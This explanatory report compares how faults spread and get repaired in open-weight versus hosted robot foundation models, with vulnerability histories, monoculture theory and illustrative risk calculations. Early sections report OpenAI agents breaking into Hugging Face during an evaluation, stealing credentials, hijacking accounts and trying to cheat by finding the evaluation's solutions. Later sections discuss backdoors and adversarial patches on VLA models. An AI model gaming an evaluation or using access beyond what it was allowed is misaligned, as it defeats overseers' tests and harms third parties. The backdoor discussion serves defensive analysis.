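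Checksums also don't help someone who downloads from the wrong place. The security company HiddenLayer found a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face that installed data-stealing software, according to Claw Times, a small site for developers of AI agents. The repository showed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, but most of the likes seemed to come from automatically created accounts, and the download count may also have been inflated. Downloads and likes are therefore weak evidence that a robot model is genuine.

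In the most serious known test of Hugging Face's security, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the system that processes uploaded data. The intruders then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and that its published software packages were clean.

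No hosted model file was found to have been altered, partly because the agents had a different goal. The company's later summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat the evaluation by finding its solutions. A saboteur with the same access might have targeted the models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post that follows the company's later corrections, notes that the agents did obtain permission to change some files, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. It also cautions that such findings cover only the records that investigators examined.

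Stealing an uploader's account would be a simpler way to tamper with a single model. In May, two months before the main attack, OpenAI's agents hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts, according to researchers cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. The researchers found no evidence that this led to a breach of the site itself. If either account had belonged to the publisher of a popular robot model, the agents might have been able to replace the model's weights under a name that makers already trusted.

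A robot maker that recorded its base model's checksum before July can compare it with the checksum of the file on Hugging Face today, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's investigation. A customer of a hosted model can't do this because it has no file to check.

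## When a fault appears, how do open and hosted models differ in spread and repair?

A host can change its model for every customer at once, so a bad update spreads as fast as a good one. A fix to an open model reaches a robot only when the robot's maker installs it, so some robots keep the fault until the slowest maker acts. The record of flaws in the software around GR00T and LeRobot suggests that even the first fix can take months.

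### From the first broken jug to a warning

Suppose ten robot makers use a base model that fails to detect clear glass against a bright window, and one of their robots knocks a glass jug off a table in a care home.

A technician from the robot's maker will probably investigate a fault first. According to Jayaraj, the team compares the last good cycle with the faulty one before blaming the model, and often finds a mundane cause such as a shifted fixture. This makes sense if most faults are local, but ten makers can then mistake one shared fault for ten local ones. A host is more likely to see the pattern because every customer's camera images pass through its servers. But Jayaraj points out that these images can show a miss without showing why the gripper lost the part, and that contracts limit the pooling of customers' data.

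Once someone recognises the fault, a host can write to all its customers, but the developer of an open model has no list of everyone who uses it. Casper and colleagues note that even researchers find it hard to track who uses open models. A maker that has found the fault can post it on the model's public page, though few companies are keen to publicise their robots' faults. The other nine makers will see the post only if they read that page.

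Any robot maker can switch off its own robots, but only a model's host can withdraw the model from all its users. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated chatbot flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Deleting an open model from its download page makes new copies harder to get but does not affect existing ones.

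Withdrawing a model is riskier when it controls a machine, because the robot may be holding something. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* describes a common setup in which the robot works through a queue of actions while a server calculates the next batch. If the server stops responding, the queue soon runs out, and the robot maker's own software has to handle whatever the robot is holding. A host that shuts down a dangerous model therefore relies on each customer having planned for this.

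### Merging a fix into a fine-tuned model

If the fault is in the weights, the developer of an open model can retrain the base model and publish a new version. Each maker then has to combine the correction with its own fine-tuning. Let B stand for the old base model's parameters, Δ for the changes the maker's fine-tuning made to them, and δ for the developer's correction:

the robot's current model = B + Δ

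the corrected base model = B + δ

the simplest merge = B + δ + Δ

A maker can calculate the last line in minutes. LoRA makes this especially easy because it keeps the maker's changes in a small separate file, which the maker can load on top of the new base.

The sum may not work, though. The maker trained Δ to suit B, and two changes that are harmless separately can interfere with each other inside a neural network. Repeating the fine-tuning on the corrected base is safer, but it requires the original recordings. If the developer has switched to another VLM, as NVIDIA did for GR00T N1.7, the two sets of parameters no longer match and the maker must fine-tune again.

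The maker must then validate the result on its own machine, and detecting a small drop in success can take thousands of trial runs (see the previous section). A small company might reasonably decide that a rare problem with jugs does not justify that much testing.

A host that fine-tunes models for its customers also has to repeat the fine-tuning for each of them, but it already has their recordings and the computing hardware. It usually doesn't have their robots, so it is faster partly because it skips the final test on the robot, unless it gives customers time to run that test themselves.

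An example with invented numbers shows how much delays can matter. Suppose each of the ten makers has 100 robots, and the developer needs ten days to produce a fix. If the model is hosted, all 1,000 robots run the faulty version for ten days, which is 10,000 robot-days. If it is open, and nine makers take another 30 days to merge and test the fix while the tenth never does, the total after 100 days is 46,000 robot-days (900 × 40 + 100 × 100). A host that withdraws the model after two days reduces its total to 2,000, but its customers' robots stand idle for the other eight days.

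A maker with open weights can also retrain its own model instead of waiting for a host to repair it. If it does so by the fourth day, its 100 robots accumulate 400 robot-days of exposure, compared with 1,000 if it had waited. Tools for this kind of repair are improving. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) introduces a program that lets a person watch the robot, take control when it goes wrong and record the correction as data for the next round of fine-tuning. But unless the maker publishes its fix, the other nine makers' robots still can't see the jug.

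### Security flaws in GR00T's code

Readers can follow some real repairs in public vulnerability records, which cover the code around the models but not the weights. The table lists the flaws disclosed in LeRobot and in the software for running GR00T.

| Software | Reported to developer | Made public | Copies with the flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 (two flaws) | 22 May 2025 | August 2025 | Without code change 9ca97e1 | August 2025 |
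| GR00T N1.5 (two flaws) | – | November 2025 | Without code change 7f53666 | November 2025 |
| LeRobot's policy server | December 2025 | 27 February 2026 | Versions up to 0.5.1 | Planned for version 0.6.0, released 7 July 2026 |

The more serious flaw of the first pair was in TorchSerializer, which turns data arriving over a network back into objects a program can use. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the component did not check that data properly, so a remote attacker could run any program on the machine with full administrator rights and without logging in. The other flaw, described in Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), let an attacker bypass the login check in a function meant to protect the server.

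NVIDIA published its notice on 12 August, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025), 82 days after the report. This delay is not unusual, since researchers often give a company about three months to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

NVIDIA identified the fix by a code change, not a version number. According to GCVE (2025), a public index of software vulnerabilities, the August flaw is present in every copy of the GR00T N1 software without that change. A maker that downloaded and altered the code has to search its own copy's history to find out whether it includes the fix. If its engineers pasted the faulty component into another program, they may have no such history to search.

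Two more flaws followed in November 2025. *CVE-2025-33183* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates one to 18 November, and Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T* (2025) traces it to TorchSerializer also. A maker that had promptly installed the August fix would have had to patch the same component again three months later.

Makers also got conflicting advice on how quickly to act. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned of "critical" flaws, INCIBE gives one of them a score of 7.8 out of 10, and Cybersecurity Help rates the two as medium and low. Cybersecurity Help describes the TorchSerializer flaw as involving an attacker who already has access to the machine, which makes it less alarming than the August flaw. A maker that read only one of these notices might have installed the update immediately or left it for the next quarter,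 depending on which one it read.

### Seven months to a LeRobot release

LeRobot can run a model on one computer, the policy server, while a separate program on the robot carries out the movements. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends this set-up for π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA because these models are slow to produce each batch of actions. Makers who chose different base models can therefore run the same server code.

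That code read incoming data in pickle, an older format whose data can run a program when opened. The connection was unencrypted and required no login, so anyone who could reach the server over a network could take over the machine. GCVE (2026) lists both the server and the robot's own program as vulnerable and rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

A takeover of the robot's program is more worrying for people nearby. An intruder could send the motors any command and might be able to change speed limits set in software on the same computer. A separate controller with its own limits, or a stop button wired directly to the power supply, would still work.

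A researcher using the name chenpinji first reported the flaw in December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). LeRobot's team acknowledged it in January and said this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck then found the flaw independently and confirmed it in version 0.4.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists three later releases that also have it.

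Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, told users that people had mainly used the toolkit for research and prototypes, so "deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now". Lobstein, who was more critical, pointed out that Hugging Face had created the safetensors format because pickle is dangerous, and that LeRobot's developers had added comments to make an automatic security checker ignore the risky lines.

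The flaw was still unfixed at the end of April. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* lists version 0.6.0 as the planned fix. Hugging Face released that version on 7 July, about seven months after the first report and 130 days after the flaw became public. Its announcement covers new models, benchmarks and "hundreds of bug fixes" but does not mention this flaw. GCVE's record, updated a week later, ends the vulnerable range at 0.5.1, which implies but does not confirm that 0.6.0 is safe. A cautious maker would check the code itself, which is possible because the code is public.

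Updating can also conflict with keeping a working robot. Version 0.6.0 replaced GR00T N1.5 with N1.7, and Hugging Face told anyone who still needed N1.5 to stay on version 0.5.1, the last one with the known flaw. A maker with an N1.5 descendant could move to N1.7 and repeat its fine-tuning and validation, or stay on 0.5.1 and keep the server off any network an outsider can reach. A maker with a capable programmer could also repair 0.5.1, starting from a proposed code change that GCVE links to and the US National Vulnerability Database labels a patch.

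These records include no attack on a real robot. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in April that a working demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it. By the end of September, a standard forecasting system estimated the chance of an attack within the next 30 days at about 1%.

### Who installs the fix?

Vulnerability notices show when a fix became available but not how many users installed it. The best-known precedent for studying installation is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt connections. The flaw became public in April 2014 and let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly in the following weeks and reported the results in *The Matter of Heartbleed*.

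The researchers estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites were initially vulnerable. Most of these sites installed the fix quickly, but patching leveled off after about two weeks. Almost two months after the announcement, about 3% of secure sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. In an experiment covering 150,000 vulnerable machines, the researchers warned some operators before others, and the group warned first installed the fix at a rate nearly 50% higher than the rest.

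A robot maker would probably take longer to fix a base model than a website took to fix Heartbleed, because merging new weights and testing a robot takes much more work than installing a corrected copy of OpenSSL and restarting a server. Researchers were able to scan for unrepaired web servers because those servers respond to anyone who contacts them, but most robots sit behind a company's or household's own network. Researchers could not count unrepaired robots this way, so old models might stay in use for a long time without anyone noticing.

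The warning experiment is more encouraging. There are far fewer robot makers than website operators, and a developer of open weights could invite them to leave a contact address when they download a model. Some would decline, but the developer could at least write to the others. Casper and colleagues also recommend staged deployment, in which a developer gives a limited group access before releasing the weights to everyone. If a fault appears during this stage, the developer can still recall the model, at least if the group uses it on the developer's servers or has agreed to delete its copies.

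### Gemini Robotics on the network and on the robot

Google DeepMind runs some of its robot models on its servers and others on the robot, which affects how each one is repaired. In June 2026, Jayaraj described Gemini Robotics 1.5 as the model that turns images and instructions into motor commands, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as a planner above it that reasons about space, checks progress and calls other software. Google has since introduced version 2 of both, along with an On-Device model for selected partners.

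Google can correct the hosted planner on its own servers, and customers' robots then use the new version without installing anything. Distributing a correction to the On-Device model is much like distributing a fix for open weights, since each partner must install it and retest its robots. However, Google knows who its partners are and can contact them all. A partner without the right to alter the weights may have to wait for Google, whereas an openpi user could attempt its own repair.

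Hosted providers often let customers choose a model version and announce when it will shut down. Until then, a robot maker can test the replacement on its own robots. After that it can't go back, even if the new version does worse on its task. Open-weight models have no such deadline. Hugging Face dropped GR00T N1.5 from new versions of LeRobot, but makers can still run it for as long as they like. This protects them from unwanted changes, but it also lets old faults persist.

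The update rules matter most for safety functions, such as the safe stop that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can trigger when people come too close. If Google improves the model's detection of people, every robot that uses it becomes safer on the same day. If an update makes detection worse, or the connection fails, they all lose that protection at once. A maker can limit the damage by programming the robot to stop when the model has not answered for a set time, but then a network failure halts the whole fleet.

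### When the service stops

Devices that depend on a remote service have already failed in this way, though the known cases caused more inconvenience than danger. In October 2025, a large Amazon Web Services outage left owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected mattress covers unable to adjust their beds' temperature. In response, the company added local control over Bluetooth.

A hosted service can also end permanently. Embodied, the maker of a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie relied on remote servers for its conversations, so families learned that a robot costing several hundred dollars would soon stop working. Embodied later released software that let owners run the server software themselves, so some of the robots could keep working without the company's hosting.

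Neither product moves like a robot arm, and a toy that goes silent is much less dangerous than an arm that stops while holding a pan of hot oil. But the pattern would be the same for a hosted robot model. 中村's report of connection problems in early uses of Physical Intelligence's service suggests a maker should expect some interruptions even if the provider stays in business.

An open model running on the robot does not depend on a remote server. If Hugging Face's site went down for a week, makers could not download new models, but robots that already had theirs would keep working. Makers who run an open model's policy server on a rented cloud machine lose this advantage because their robots still need the network.

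### A hosted planner above an open model

Some new systems use both arrangements in the same robot. NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 under a reasoning model that plans the task and checks progress. When a part falls or the task stalls, the reasoning model can call on other tools before GR00T 2 continues. 易 reports that, in 100 assembly attempts for each of three kinds of toy, the robot succeeded 97 or 98 times with the reasoning model and 71 to 84 times without it.

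The reasoning model in that test is unnamed. If a maker used a hosted general model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alongside GR00T 2, its robots would be exposed to two kinds of shared fault. An adversarial patch made on GR00T 2 might work on many makers' robots, and a change or outage at OpenAI would affect every robot that used Astra for planning.

In NVIDIA's own tests on toys, failures rise from 2 or 3 in 100 attempts to between 16 and 29 without the planner. If 1,000 robots from various makers were each assembling one toy when the planner service went down, failures would rise from 20 or 30 to between 160 and 290, all at about the same time. This estimate assumes that the robots carry on without the planner. If their makers had set them to stop rather than run unsupervised, there would be 1,000 stoppages instead. 易 also cautions that GR00T 2 has yet to prove itself over long periods in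 complex industrial settings.

The planner offers some protection against faults in the open model. It recovered from many of the failures in the toy test, and because it is a different model, it may detect a jug that GR00T 2 misses. How often it would is uncertain, because unrelated VLMs share many mistakes. The planner also can't interrupt a quick movement. Astra needs 18.56 seconds on average for one action, and in that time an arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second would travel more than four and a half metres. The controller and the safety stop still have to catch a bad swing.

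Repair is harder with two models because the maker must first work out which one went wrong. Jayaraj's method of comparing the last good cycle with the faulty one works only if the planner is the same in both. A maker should therefore record the planner's version and the exact instruction it sent, as well as the usual camera images and motor readings.

The two models can even fail together when neither has become worse. The planner passes its plan to the robot model as written instructions, and an updated planner may phrase them differently. In Fei and colleagues' tests, rewording an instruction made several VLAs fail more often, though GR00T 2 was not among those VLAs and may cope better. If it doesn't, a hosted update that improves the plans could make thousands of robots worse at carrying them out. A robot maker can guard against this without waiting for either company by testing a short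 list of instructions on its robot and having its own software translate every plan into one of them.

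## Under what conditions does openness raise or lower the shared risk?

Openness lowers the shared risk if robot makers change or check the base models they download. It raises the risk if a free download draws most makers to one base model that they barely alter and are slow to repair. No study has measured these effects together in robots. People who disagree about openness mostly make different assumptions about these effects, and a simple mathematical model with invented numbers can show which assumptions matter most.

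### Does customisation make models less alike?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list less algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, among the benefits of open weights. Developers can customise open models more easily, so these models "may yield more diverse downstream model behavior". They illustrate the danger of monoculture with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put huge numbers of computers at risk because so many used Intel or ARM-based processors.

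They offer this as a plausible benefit, not an experimental result. They also expect access to weights to reduce market concentration, because more companies can compete to build products. But those companies may all choose the same free base model, in which case each new competitor would add more robots with the same possible faults.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add compared with the alternatives. They designed this test for deliberate misuse, but it also applies to shared faults. The alternative to an open robot model is usually a hosted or licensed one, whose customers also share its faults.

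### Does a shared VLM put whole fleets at risk?

Failure-First, a robot safety research programme that also sells commercial services, takes the opposite position. Its 2026 policy brief, *Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Assessment for Shared VLM Backbones*, claims that an attack that works on one robot is likely to work on every robot built on the same VLM. As evidence, it counts 42 kinds of attack on VLAs, at least 30 of which target the VLM and not the action head.

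The patch experiments support part of this claim, since patches made on Prismatic harmed both OpenVLA and UniVLA. But patches made on PaliGemma barely affected π0.5, so models that share a VLM do not necessarily share a weakness.

The brief's main evidence is weaker than it looks. The brief cites *BadVLA* as showing that a single backdoor attack worked almost every time on both OpenVLA and π0 without modification. The *BadVLA* paper in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings has different authors and a later date than the one cited. It tests OpenVLA and SpatialVLA but not π0, and the attacker has to plant the backdoor in each model during training. Even a result on OpenVLA and π0 would not show that sharing a VLM is dangerous, because OpenVLA is built on Prismatic and π0 on PaliGemma.

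Failure-First also lists success rates of 22% to 100% for different attacks. The 100% rate comes from ten trials, so the true rate could be about 74%. None of these rates measures how often the same attack works on robots from two makers. Failure-First acknowledges that nobody has tested transfer on a large scale or built a numerical model of fleet-wide risk.

Its leading example is Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 in robots from Boston Dynamics, Apptronik and Agility. Gemini is a closed model, so if the warning is right, it applies to any popular model, open or closed.

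### What hiring can and can't teach about robots

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that monoculture can do harm even without an attack or sudden shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

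Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires. (The calculation uses the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for humans and 0.46 for the algorithm.)

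| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each averages 6.18, less than the 6.21 if both relied on humans. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the worst candidate second, the firm that hires second takes that person because it has no independent judgement to correct the mistake.

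Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this outcome if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

Robots don't usually compete in this way. If one maker's robot picks up a jug, other makers' robots still have their own jugs to pick up. Ten makers who switch to a more accurate model will therefore have fewer failures on average, even if they all choose the same model.

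The hiring result also applies when robots depend on each other or on a common resource. A second robot that checks the first one's work adds little if it makes the same errors. If many robots fail in the same week, their owners compete for the same technicians. Each maker has a reason to choose the most accurate model, and none has to pay for the delays it causes other makers' customers.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics exaggerate the problem. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). This defence is weaker for robots, because the number that fail in a given week is not fixed. If every base model is equally likely to have a fault, sharing one model leaves the average number of faulty robots unchanged but concentrates them in fewer,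 larger incidents.

Their point about detection applies better to robots. A single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and remove, because every hiring decision follows from one ranking. A published audit of a shared base model can likewise make its flaws easier to find and remove.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms can bring more information to a decision than one equally good algorithm. They suggest combining the algorithms into an "ensemble" that everyone uses, but are unsure whether this is practical. For robots, simply averaging the models' outputs could be dangerous. If one model moves the arm to the left of a glass and another to the right, the average path goes through the glass.

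Others have extended the hiring model. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies how large the loss can become, which the original theorem does not determine. In *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), more correlation makes the overall outcome more efficient, but unequal correlation can widen the gap between groups. A similar gap could appear in robotics if small makers can afford only light fine-tuning and so keep more shared faults than large ones.

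### Can fine-tuning remove a blind spot?

In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold asked whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid making the same mistakes. They studied models that answer yes-or-no questions and measured the chance that all of them get the same case wrong.

The answer depends on where the mistakes come from. If the training data contain no example of a rare case, every model trained on them is likely to fail on it, so training more models on the same data won't help. Suppose clear glass against a window appears in one of every 1,000 recordings. A set of 1,000 independent recordings has a 37% chance of containing no example, and lowering that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 recordings.

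Other mistakes come from random choices made during training. Repeating the training with new random choices can then help. Under Cohen and colleagues' assumptions, the chance that every model fails falls exponentially with the number of models. They also draw on an earlier result that, for a fixed amount of data, two models trained on separate halves may fail together less often than one model trained on everything and used twice. Robot makers that pool their recordings could therefore get models that are more accurate but also more alike.

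A shared base model is another source of joint mistakes, because repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix a blind spot in the base. Let q be the chance that a descendant of a particular base model fails on a given case. The chance that k descendants of the same base all fail is the average of qᵏ over the base models that developers might have produced. This is at least as large as (the average of q)ᵏ, the chance if each descendant had a separate base.

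### An illustrative model of two makers

The same reasoning gives a simple model of robots. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a base model has a particular fault with probability p. The fault survives a maker's fine-tuning with probability h, and an audit by the maker then finds and removes it with probability a. If the base model has the fault, the probability that a descendant keeps it is

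g = h(1 − a)

Assume that makers keep or lose the fault independently, and that no descendant has it unless the base model does. Let X be 1 if the first maker's robots have the fault and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the second maker.

P(X = 1) = P(Y = 1) = pg

P(X = 1 and Y = 1) = pg²

covariance = pg² − (pg)² = pg²(1 − p)

variance of X = variance of Y = pg(1 − pg)

The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

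correlation = (1 − p)g / (1 − pg)

The table uses p = 0.1. With a = 0.25, h = 0.8 gives g = 0.6 and h = 0.3 gives g = 0.225.

| g | One maker has the fault | Both have it | Both would have it if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6% | 3.6% | 0.36% | 0.57 |
| 0.225 | 2.25% | 0.51% | 0.05% | 0.21 |

Fine-tuning and auditing therefore make shared faults rarer and less correlated. The ratio H that Bommasani and colleagues used would not show this improvement, because here it equals 1/p = 10 for every value of g.

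The correlation is probably higher for real makers, because they don't keep or lose faults independently. If they all leave a visual encoder frozen, they will all keep any fault in it. If makers always kept or lost a fault together, the correlation would be 1 for any g above zero.

### How many makers does one fault reach?

Two makers' robots can be highly correlated without much effect on the public if few other makers use the same base model. Let s be the share of all makers that use it. If it has the fault, the share of makers affected is

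s × g = s × h(1 − a)

For comparison, suppose all makers instead use four hosted providers of equal size, and a fault in one provider affects all of its customers. One fault then affects 25% of makers. The next table shows the open model's figures with a = 0.25.

| Share of makers using the open base model | Affected if h = 0.8 | Affected if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 7% |
| 50% | 30% | 11% |
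| 70% | 42% | 16% |

An open base model with 70% of the market spreads a fault further than a hosted provider if fine-tuning rarely removes the fault, but less far if fine-tuning usually removes it. Both spread it equally far at g = 0.36.

This comparison favours openness because it assumes that hosted customers always keep the fault. Physical Intelligence fine-tunes its hosted model on each customer's recordings, which might remove faults as often as a maker's own fine-tuning does. In that case, h would apply equally to hosted and open models. With h = 0.3, a hosted fault would reach 7.5% of makers, compared with 16% for a fault in the open model. An open-model fault would reach fewer makers only if the open model's market share were below a third.

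The 25% figure may also be too low, because hosted providers can share faults. The patches that Fu and colleagues made on OpenVLA also harmed other teams' models, and Kim and colleagues found that competing companies' language models often give the same wrong answer.

Having four hosted providers also means four chances of a fault. If each has a fault with probability 0.1, independently of the others, then on average 10% of makers have faulty robots. With an open model that has 70% of the market and h = 0.8, the average is 4.2%, or 7.2% if the other makers use hosted models with the same fault rate. But the chance that more than 40% of makers are affected at once is about 10% with the open model and 5% with the four hosted providers. Openness could therefore lower the average number of faulty robots and still make a very large incident more likely.

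### How long does the fault last?

How long a fault lasts matters as much as how many makers it affects. Suppose 100 makers use one open model, 60 of them keep its fault (g = 0.6), and each takes 90 days to repair it. The total exposure is 60 × 90 = 5,400 maker-days. If the same 100 makers use one hosted model and the host repairs the fault in 10 days, the total is 100 × 10 = 1,000 maker-days.

The open model breaks even if its makers take an average of about 17 days (1,000 ÷ 60) to make a repair. In general, the break-even time is the host's repair time divided by g. If fine-tuning removes more faults and g is 0.225, the break-even time is about 44 days.

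The limit on repair time can be much tighter when the open model has a larger market share. If 70% of makers use the open model and g = 0.6, a fault in it affects 42 of every 100 makers. A fault at a hosted provider with a quarter of the market affects 25. The open model's makers must then finish repairs within six days to match a hosted provider's ten-day repair.

A few slow makers can use up this allowance. If 54 of the 60 affected makers finish in ten days and the other six take a year, the total is 2,730 maker-days, well above the hosted figure.

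Openness does better if hosts often introduce new faults. Suppose a host releases six versions a year, each with a 10% chance of a fault that lasts ten days. The expected total for 100 makers is 600 maker-days a year. If makers using an open model keep one version all year, the expected total is 540 (10% of 5,400), even with the slow 90-day repair. However, they also miss any improvements in later versions.

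### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

Most of the inputs are guesses, and some that have evidence rely on experiments that measured something slightly different.

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the base model has the fault | 0.1 | Guess |
| h, survival through fine-tuning | 0.8 or 0.3 | Some evidence, from attacks in simulation and on one robot arm |
| a, chance that an audit removes it | 0.25 | Guess |
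| s, market share of the open base model | 0.7 | Guess, because download counts mostly reflect experiments |
| Share of each hosted provider | 25% | Guess |
| Repair time, open model | 90 days | Weak evidence, from flaws in software and not in weights |
| Repair time, hosted model | 10 days | Guess |

The two values of h are close to the range that researchers have measured for a single backdoor method. In *BadVLA*'s experiments, a backdoor planted with one LIBERO suite still had an attack success rate of 71% to 100% after further fine-tuning on another suite. When the INFUSE researchers tested the same method on OpenVLA, it averaged 32%. These figures measure attack success rather than the share of makers that keep a fault, so they only roughly approximate h. The survival rate of everyday faults is unknown.

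New defences could raise a for some faults. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes a method that checks for signs of a visual trigger while the robot runs, then replaces the suspicious part of the image with plausible content. It makes backdoor attacks on OpenVLA and π0.5 succeed less often, without retraining. In the model, this would have the same effect as removing the backdoor, but it would not help a robot that fails to see a glass jug.

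### What if one maker publishes its findings?

In the calculations above, each maker keeps its audit result to itself. Suppose instead that ten makers independently audit the same base model, each with a 25% chance of finding the fault, and any that finds it tells the others. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If every maker acts on a warning, the share affected when s = 0.7 and h = 0.8 falls from 42% to about 3%.

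Not every maker will act. If only half of those who missed the fault act, about 23% of makers are affected, slightly fewer than when one of four hosted providers has a fault. The two shares are equal when about 44% act. Failure-First recommends a register of which robots use which VLM, which would help warnings reach the right companies.

Publishing helps less if the makers all use the same audit tools. If those tools have a 25% chance of catching the fault for everyone and otherwise miss it for everyone, the average share affected stays at 42%.

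Hosted models can also benefit from shared findings, since one customer's report may lead the provider to fix the fault for all its customers. But outsiders have fewer ways to find faults in hosted models.

Attackers can also use a public warning about a backdoor, or a patch for it, to work out what to try on robots whose makers haven't yet responded. A maker that finds a backdoor would do better to first privately warn the developer and any other makers it can reach. Early publication is an easier choice for a fault that nobody can exploit, such as failing to see a glass jug, because it helps makers without giving anyone a way to cause harm.
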